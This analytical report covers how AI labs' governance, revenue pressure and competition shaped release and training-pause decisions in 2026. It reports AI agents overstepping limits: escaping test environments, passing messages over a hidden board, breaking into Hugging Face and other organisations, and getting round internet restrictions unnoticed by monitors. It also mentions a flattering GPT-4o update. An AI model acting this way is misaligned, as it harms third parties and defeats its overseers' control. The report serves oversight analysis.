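Anthropic makes a similar case for its own founders. It told investors that it had decided not to build image and video models, which could have made money, in order to use the computing power for research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Both decisions are evidence of what the founders wanted, but they came before the Class F share existed, so the founders' extra votes played no part in them. The votes could make such policies easier to continue now that public investors own shares.

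But founders can also use their votes to release a model against everyone else's advice. Investors usually press for growth, but they may also want caution, because a disaster could destroy the value of their shares. Pension funds, which own shares in many companies, would lose from widespread harm even if one AI developer profited from it. Founders who control the vote can override these cautious shareholders as well as those pressing for growth.

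Much therefore depends on the founder's judgement and on whether anyone else can check it. Zuckerberg or Musk can decide alone, whereas Dario Amodei would need three other founders to use the Class F share, and even together they could not remove the trust's directors. Anthropic's founders are less of a check on each other than seven strangers would be, because some have worked together for more than a decade and two are siblings. But any of them can object without losing their vote, whereas Meta's independent directors can't count on keeping theirs.

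The founders also have fortunes in Anthropic shares. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal gain but doesn't remove the incentive to raise the share price, since a founder who expects the money to do good may want the gift to be as large as possible.

Founder votes can also outlast the reasons for granting them. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that founders' control becomes harder to justify as their skills become outdated and as they sell shares, which leaves them bearing less of the cost of their mistakes. Anthropic requires its founders to keep a minimum number of shares and ends their special vote when too few remain. Until then, Class F carries 50.1% of the vote even if every founder has sold down to that minimum.

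## How revenue, share sales and rivalry press on release decisions

Founders who hold most of the votes can ignore their shareholders, but they still need customers to pay for the next model. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it has to keep releasing more capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those releases.

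### Revenue from the newest models

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. Financial Express put quarterly revenue at $16.96 billion, so those models earned more than $13.5 billion in three months. Holding a model back wouldn't cost the company all of that, because many customers would keep using the previous version, but they could also leave. About 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, noted that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue and that many customers had no long-term contract.

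Anthropic's costs are much harder to adjust. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and it must pay for much of that capacity even if it doesn't use it. The company warned that slower growth could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Anthropic could still afford to delay a release briefly. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it had spent about $9 billion on computing in the previous six months. A delay of a month or two would harm its position against rivals more than its survival. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi linked the slower growth of the third quarter to a period when Claude models had lost ground in practical quality. If he is right, customers respond to a better rival model within months. Freely downloadable models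 also trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in Yeni Şafak.

Safeguards on a model already in use cost money too. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so it earns more from them the longer an investigation takes.

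### Selling shares to the public

Investors value a company like Anthropic on its expected growth, so releasing a strong model shortly before a share sale could raise the share price. Anthropic's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October. Its status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the shares further, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". She asked whether competition from less restricted Chinese models would make American companies reconsider their safeguards. There is no public evidence that Anthropic brought a release forward for its IPO.

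OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026. On 12 September, Altman said that it would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so "given everything happening with safety", and that the company felt no pressure to go public, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026). *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as saying OpenAI had "a lot of stuff to do" on safety and alignment first.

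Safety may well have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 listing when Altman cited it. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was considering a delay to 2027. In August Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier listing, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). She added that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI also delayed to see how the market received Anthropic.

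The postponement removed a deadline, but investors still have an interest in OpenAI's results. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Brockman's December memo made revenue the most important business metric. That doesn't contradict Altman, since a company can still put safety above every business metric, but staff now know which one their managers will watch most closely.

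### Executives and employees with shares

NDTV Profit reported that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, and that Altman, who has the final say on releases, turned down equity when they set up the company. If a delayed model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, Brockman would lose about $3 billion on paper. Altman would lose nothing directly, though he could lose money through his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. He now regrets refusing the shares and has called the decision a "big trust-destroying thing".

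We can't infer either man's motives from his finances. Someone with $30 billion may care little about another $3 billion, and someone without shares may want to win for prestige or because he believes in the product. Brockman would also lose more money than Altman from a disastrous release. The difference in their shareholdings would matter most if Altman designated Brockman to approve a model.

Shares can also discourage employees from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision, and the company dropped it. Such an agreement makes outsiders less likely to hear that someone objected to a release, though it doesn't bring the release forward.

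### A rival's conference and the testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date before safety staff finished their work, and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

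The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's event. Its sources said a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, a risk the company tracked at the time. OpenAI's assessment, published in August, rated the model a medium risk, and the company's rules then allowed it to release models with that rating. The deadline seems to have shortened the testing, but the accounts conflict on whether more time would have changed the decision.

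Other OpenAI models besides GPT-4o also had short tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine some of the company's newer models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told the newspaper that OpenAI had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests can save time without lowering standards, so a shorter testing period does not necessarily mean less careful testing.

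### Why safety staff left

Jan Leike announced his resignation two days after the GPT-4o launch. He complained about computing power and wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, but he did not blame GPT-4o. Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do".

Anthropic's safety researchers also compete for resources. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company told investors it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. Anthropic had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. One week of data isn't enough to tell whether commercial work displaced safety research, and some safety research needs little computing power.

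In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about the pressure, inside the company and in society, to set aside what matters most. He did not name a release that this pressure had changed. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". He said AI systems were improving quickly while nobody yet knew how to control them safely, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Neither company responded to WYSO's requests for comment, but within days both chief executives publicly called for AI development to slow down.

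Coxon complained about the race as a whole. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October made a more specific accusation about their own employer's priorities. Heidecke's exit in July is weaker evidence than either, because no public account ties it to commercial pressure. Counting safety departures without considering the reasons for them would therefore overstate what they reveal about releases.

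### Models that speed up the company's own research

A company can benefit from a model without selling it. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, including models Anthropic had not released. Employees using the most capable of these models said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

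Internal deployment is harder to stop than a release. If Anthropic withholds a model from customers, it loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one. If it also bars its researchers from using the model, it loses that help while rivals keep using their own models. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI.

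Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* quoted the company's warning to investors that this research could make its models advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop" safety measures. New models might arrive too fast for Anthropic to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In an amended filing, Anthropic added that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress, and that it had not always noticed past accelerations promptly. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company was considering a policy change to keep people in control of the work. Prospectuses tend to list every conceivable risk because a company that omits one may be sued. The admission about past accelerations is more informative than these warnings because it describes past events.

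### The pledge Anthropic dropped

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet its safety requirements. The second version kept the main promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But under this version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without similar protection.

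Version 3.0, of February 2026, made that exception more like the general rule. According to TIME, Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

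Tech Trenches, a critical blog, accepted that logic and found it alarming. It argued that Anthropic had replaced a rule that could have prevented a release with roadmaps that the company writes and grades itself, and that this had not required anyone to act in bad faith. The blog noted that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, but said it could not show that one caused the other. Kaplan's explanation is direct evidence that competition influenced the change, but it is not evidence about the IPO.

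Critics had complained of a similar retreat before. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, although it had promised in its 2023 policy to define the fourth level first, including early-warning tests for it. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced that policy and that it had defined the abilities that would trigger the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

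The new pledge is weakest when the race is close, which is also when the pressure to release is greatest. Kaplan's best defence is that a pause by a company with no lead would do little to slow anyone else. Even after dropping its earlier pledge, Anthropic delayed the start of training for one advanced model by more than a month in 2026 to improve its protection against theft.

### Two arguments for carrying on

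Anthropic has long argued that it can't lead on safety without building some of the most advanced models itself. Researchers who study only weak models may miss dangers that appear in strong ones. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) describes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger trying to build a deceptive model to learn whether standard training would remove the deception. Amodei has also argued that safety attracts customers, because businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

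This argument doesn't establish when a company should stop. Any developer can say that a less careful rival would take its place, and each strong release gives the others a reason to hurry. Safety researchers need access to a frontier model, but customers don't need it for that research to happen, and Anthropic already has advanced models it hasn't released. It can fairly reply that sales pay for the research, but then its safety work depends on the same revenue that creates pressure to release. A call for everyone to slow down would avoid this problem, though a market leader also gains when its competitors stop trying to catch up. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* raised that suspicion about Anthropic but judged its leaders sincere.

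OpenAI argues for gradual release, which Altman and Brockman both defend, on the grounds that a company should find its mistakes while models are still weak enough to make them survivable. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Complaints exposed the problem within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Its tests had missed the flaw, but the company later admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. OpenAI had released the update anyway because users in a trial liked it.

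That episode supports OpenAI's argument when faults are visible, limited and reversible. It provides little reassurance about a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the developer might first learn of a serious fault through a disaster. A developer can also learn a lot by releasing a model to selected customers first. Since gradual release is also the profitable choice, a company's preference for it is weak evidence of whether the company put safety or money first.

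### What would show that pressure changed a decision

The best evidence of commercial pressure would be records written before a release that show which tests safety staff asked for, what launch date executives wanted, and whether either later changed. If staff planned six weeks of testing and an executive cut it to one after a rival announced a launch, with no technical reason for the change, pressure would have altered the process. To establish that it also altered the decision, the records would need to show that staff advised against the release or could not finish testing, and that whoever made the decision went ahead because of revenue, a rival or a share sale.

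The GPT-4o case comes closest to this standard, but the public has employees' recollections of it without the test plan. For OpenAI's IPO, the useful documents would be board papers from before August, when Friar told staff to expect a listing in 2027. An assessor should also look for records that would clear a company, such as a test plan that staff completed before anyone chose the launch date.

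## Checking the rules against the releases and halts of 2026

No AI company has published the test plans or board papers behind its 2026 decisions. The public has only the companies' announcements, press reports, and one advocacy group's reconstruction of events at OpenAI. These sources usually show what a company did and the reason it gave, but seldom who made the decision. The most damaging choice of the year was to let a test continue, on the advice of unnamed staff who were handling a technical incident.

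### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the company kept every model of this class from the public, partly because Mythos was extremely good at getting around cybersecurity defences. Anthropic's stated reason was the model's capabilities, rather than an attack it had already carried out.

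No published rule clearly required Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The company had dropped its binding pledge to pause two months earlier, and a board member contrasted the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. The restriction is therefore evidence that a company may hold back a valuable model without having promised to. Without a binding rule, Anthropic was also free to lift the restriction when it chose.

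Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public on 9 June. At first it quietly downgraded certain requests to the model, but it changed this practice after critics objected. It is not publicly known who approved the April restriction or who lifted it. Anthropic has not said how much it lost in sales over those two months, but the amount could be large because the company earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

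The Next Web wrote that after the release Anthropic "watched the White House shut it all down". If the government made Anthropic withdraw the model, it went further than the company's board or trust is known to have gone that year. Any withdrawal can't have lasted, because Anthropic later updated both its Mythos and Fable models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

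### The tests that OpenAI let continue

From May to July 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped the closed environments where the company trained and tested them, found ways to exchange messages, and eventually broke into Hugging Face. Staff had several chances to stop them. Not For Private Gain wants stricter oversight of OpenAI, but its timeline of these events relies largely on details the company released.

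- In May, a team noticed agents from separate tests using an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance.
- On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity by agents linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

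The attack began on 11 July, according to OpenAI's incident report. The company took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

The advice of 27 June may have seemed reasonable at the time. An evaluation of hacking ability is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so the responders could have mistaken an escape for the test working as planned. They also lacked some of the evidence they needed. OpenAI acknowledged that its automatic monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

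The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then the agents had crashed a server, and an OpenAI employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Patching the server closed one gap but didn't change the models' tendency to look for others. OpenAI's repairs erased the message board in early July, and within three days the agents had found another way to communicate.

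It is not publicly known who the responders were, whether they consulted a manager before giving their advice, or who approved the restart. Security had reportedly moved to Greg Brockman's side of the company in March, and safety to Mark Chen's, so each man was responsible for part of this work, though that doesn't show that either knew about these tests. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure days before the attack.

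OpenAI's written release procedure gives the final decision to the chief executive or his designee, but OpenAI wasn't releasing these models. Whoever was handling the incident could apparently decide to keep testing them without referring the decision upward. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) might have taken a different view of the server crash, since its job is to assess what a model can do, but there is no public evidence that anyone asked it.

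It is also unknown whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said after the attack that the committee would oversee the investigation. The SSC could have demanded information or pressed management to stop the tests before the attack, though its clearest power is to halt a release. Its members are part-time directors, who were unlikely to discover a message board that OpenAI's own researchers had seen and misunderstood.

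Around 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The consequences for OpenAI included weeks of lost training and California's lawsuit.

### The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, specifically reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment. It also shifted resources towards safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026) and added security controls at the same time (Kahn, 2026). It kept its largest planned frontier run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

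OpenAI paused because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain, usually critical of OpenAI, cited the pause as a sign that the company's Preparedness Framework was still having some effect. But the framework requires a halt only once a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not place Astra at that level until 1 September, so the pause came before the rule required it. OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before announcing that a model had crossed the threshold. The public doesn't know who ordered the pause or the restart, or whether the SSC reviewed them.

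Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs that summer and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It disclosed this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The tests involved went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so Anthropic had missed some of the break-ins for up to three months.

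Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its in-house tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

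Both companies announced these training pauses after they had begun, and Anthropic did so after most of the training had resumed. Customers and investors could not have noticed the pauses from outside. The cost of the pauses and the names of the people who ordered them are not public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about risk, so the trustees may have discussed the company's pause, but no public record shows that they did.

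### Releasing GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after placing it at the Critical level. It first gave access to selected organisations and kept the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers. Its precautions included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and better protection of the model's weights.

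OpenAI could argue that specifying these safeguards satisfied its halt rule. Nobody outside the company could check that claim, because the framework still had no written standard for Critical safeguards. Under the rules, Sam Altman or his designee makes the final decision, but OpenAI has not said which of them approved the release, and it has not published the advisory group's recommendation.

The SSC's part is also unclear. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had testified in May that the committee does a final review of models, so it probably reviewed Astra. If it did, any objections it raised did not stop the release, but it could have asked for some of the restrictions.

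People had made other important decisions about Astra before that review. Not For Private Gain repeated a rumour that the model uses a technique that makes it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the rumour is true, somebody accepted that trade-off while designing or training the model, when no release rule required the chief executive's approval. By September, undoing that choice would probably have meant retraining much of the model.

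Anthropic and OpenAI both kept dangerous cyber abilities from most users, but Anthropic held back the public version of Mythos for two months, while OpenAI planned to offer Astra to paying customers within days. The difference may reflect better safeguards at OpenAI by September, or greater pressure on OpenAI to release because Anthropic already had a comparable model on sale, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

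### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI agent training on a search task used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service. User images leaked as a result, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. OpenAI agents had also got into government websites without permission. The company stopped the affected run and then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

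Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that the pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They cited it as an example of how hard it is to decide to pause without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They offered this as a reason for shared rules, but it also suggests that OpenAI's leaders considered their rivals when deciding how long to stop.

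According to accounts that rely on OpenAI's statements, the pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, though Webtekno wrote at the start of December that it was unclear whether it had ended. OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, but the public doesn't know who judged them good enough.

During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns behind the decision. This fits the public explanation by Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, that the model fell short on staying within what a user had authorised. None of the reports mentions anyone being harmed by GPT-6.1 Astra, so this is OpenAI's clearest case of stopping a release before the model caused harm.

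Circumstances made stopping easier, though. OpenAI had already halted much of its work on its most capable models, and several governments had reason to be angry with it. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, so withholding an update did less damage to the business than withholding a company's only flagship would. A refusal to launch in an ordinary month, with a rival ahead, would be stronger evidence of how much the researchers' concerns influence decisions. It is not public whether Altman made this decision himself or whether the SSC reviewed it.

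### Google and Meta

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave only a limited group access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google did not slow its other launches much. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a polemical source but the most specific on these dates, reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

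Two weeks before the Argon announcement, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its cyber abilities. The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two, KTVU reported. Google disclosed the break-ins after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. There is no public record of Google halting training in response, or of who decided to restrict Argon.

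Meta's Muse model also broke into another company during cyber testing by the security firm Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access, and the incident became public on 5 August. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down. His votes give him the final say at Meta, whether or not he made this decision personally. The length and cost of the delay are not public.

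### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

In its next halt, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training a model, from November to January, before any incident had forced it to, according to Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the main passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to hold the next models to stricter alignment and security requirements than Anthropic could meet at the time.

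In that passage, "we" is the only description of who decided. It could mean Amodei and a few executives, the seven founders, or the board. The choice didn't need a shareholder vote, and Anthropic has published no evidence that the board or the trust took part.

The essay also covered Anthropic's decisions to pause the general release of new frontier models and delay the full internal deployment of one of them, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Freedom Bunker reported that the release pause would last until Anthropic got better at flagging misuse. Anthropic itself will judge whether it has met that condition, which has no deadline.

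Anthropic also introduced a standing rule. Staff may not use a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help build later models for its first 14 days, except for safety work. This is meant to give people time to study a model before it speeds up work on the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He said Anthropic might lengthen its own period, and even a short wait keeps staff from using a new model to build its successor right away. Two weeks would have been too short to catch the problem at OpenAI, where agents used a message board for nearly two months before the attack.

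To make use of the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but readers can't conclude much from that number without knowing how serious the issues were.

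One commenter on LessWrong asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the next weeks refining them. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably produce a whistleblower. The staff transfers make the delay more believable, because moving senior people off model development sets that work back even if the delay suited Anthropic's schedule. Records of how Anthropic used its computers in November and December would show whether the delay was real.

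Amodei denied that a safety or security incident had caused the delay, but the company was under other pressure. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had also spread over the weekend before the essay, though Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them.

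Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45, after dipping below their $83 offering price the week before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The reason can't be determined from one day's trading, but shareholders may have welcomed the caution, or expected the regulation Amodei proposed to hurt rivals more than Anthropic. Amodei called the delays costly and said six weeks was substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

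Amodei also presented the measures as experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise. In the same essay, he wrote that the company would stop building AI altogether if it no longer believed it could do so safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei does not explain how he would reach that conclusion.

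| Case | Decision | Trigger | Who decided | Board or committee | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic limited it to selected users | Its ability to get around cyber defences | Not public | Not public | Not public | Public version on 9 June |
| OpenAI cyber evaluations, June and July | Staff let a test continue, then OpenAI restarted testing after a crash | Suspicious activity by agents | Unnamed responders advised on 27 June; who approved the restart is not public | Not public before the attack; SSC to oversee the investigation | Break-in at Hugging Face, lost training time, a lawsuit | OpenAI identified its agents about a week after the attack |
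| Anthropic testing and training, from July | Halted external cyber tests and paused riskier training | Claude's break-ins at three organisations | Not public | Not public | Several weeks of some training | Most training resumed by 1 September |
| OpenAI training, August | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run | Hugging Face attack; Astra nearing Critical | Not public | Not public | Amount not public | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
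| GPT-6 Astra, September | Released in stages, with limits on cyber abilities | Astra reached Critical, which led to the limits | Altman or a designee under the rules; which one is not public | Not public | Extra monitoring; total not public | Release began on 3 September |
| OpenAI training, September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents got past internet restrictions | Not public | Not public | "Real" competitive cost; amount not public | Resumed on 1 October by OpenAI's account |
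| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Withheld | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Not public | Not public | Not public | New release date not public |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Google limited initial access | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Google kept launching Gemini 4 models |
| Meta's Muse model, by September | Delayed | Safety and security concerns | Not public; Zuckerberg announced it | Not public | Not public | Not public |
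| Anthropic's next model, November | Postponed pretraining by at least six weeks | A higher internal standard; no incident, according to Amodei | "We", in Amodei's words | Not public | Six weeks in a close race | Pretraining due in January unless extended |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November | Paused general release; 14-day wait before new models help build others | Misuse, and AI speeding up its own development | Not public; Amodei announced it | Not public | "Costly delays"; amount not public | In force on 30 November |

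### What embedded evaluators can do

For most rows of that table, outsiders have to take the company's word for what happened. Embedded evaluators are meant to change that. They belong to an independent organisation but work inside an AI company, with almost the same access as an employee. Amodei proposed them in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its rivals did. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

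Anthropic agreed in October to have METR assess its models and safety practices. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's work came in November, and Amodei announced the 14-day wait a few weeks later. The wait addresses the problem METR measured, so the report may have influenced the decision, though Amodei has not credited it.

METR, one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, is concentrating on the largest reinforcement learning run. The Hugging Face attack came out of an evaluation, so evaluators who watch only the largest training runs could miss a similar problem. Catching it would depend largely on whether any of the other three organisations follows OpenAI's testing and can read incident records without waiting for managers to mention them.

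thezvi argues that the promise of employee-like access has not fully survived contact with reality at either company. He attributes this partly to intellectual property, which a company wants to keep from outsiders even when it has no safety problem to hide. That is a legitimate concern, because an evaluator might later work with a competitor. But an ordinary engineer at OpenAI could have come across the agents' message board by reading internal channels, and an evaluator limited to approved documents probably could not.

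None of these evaluators is known to have the power to block a release or stop a training run. They can question staff, warn executives and publish what they find, which could still make a difference. The responders might have given different advice on 27 June if they had known that an outside organisation would examine it, and a public report of the escapes in May would have alerted Hugging Face. But an executive who has decided to accept a risk can ignore an evaluator's warning if he also accepts that it may be published.

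Amodei compares the role to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside a bank. A bank takes its examiners seriously because the agency that employs them can order changes. METR and Apollo are private organisations that work under agreements with the companies they examine, and no agency with that power backs them. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Regulators would then get their information from the evaluators.

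On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed capability thresholds but no mechanism to enforce them, Webtekno reported. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An embedded evaluator could verify them, which would be a modest but practical use of the access.

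### Who stopped the models, and when

Management announced every halt the companies made in 2026. OpenAI's SSC, Anthropic's trust and the companies' boards are not publicly known to have ordered any of them. Overseers may have acted privately, as the SSC did with its two undated requests for a delay. But if a committee had forced a halt, its company would have had a reason to publicise it, to show regulators that the oversight worked.

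Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before either model was known to have harmed anyone, but both companies paused training after break-ins at other organisations, OpenAI in August and September and Anthropic in the summer. Companies expect to test a model before selling it, and a bad result gives them an obvious point at which to stop. Training and testing have no such point unless someone creates one. Anthropic's six-week delay is the exception, though it came after four months of incidents across the industry.

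Outsiders also did much of the detecting. Hugging Face made the attack on it public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins after a newspaper asked about them. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records, which is more encouraging, but it searched them in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

The most important choices before the Hugging Face attack were probably made far below the level that written rules cover. OpenAI's framework sends release decisions to the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the evaluation that led to the attack continued on the advice of incident responders. Requiring Altman's approval for every suspicious log entry would be unworkable. A narrower rule could let any responder stop a test without permission and require a senior safety official to approve its restart. OpenAI's Control Room system makes stopping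 a test technically easy, but it doesn't settle who may restart one.

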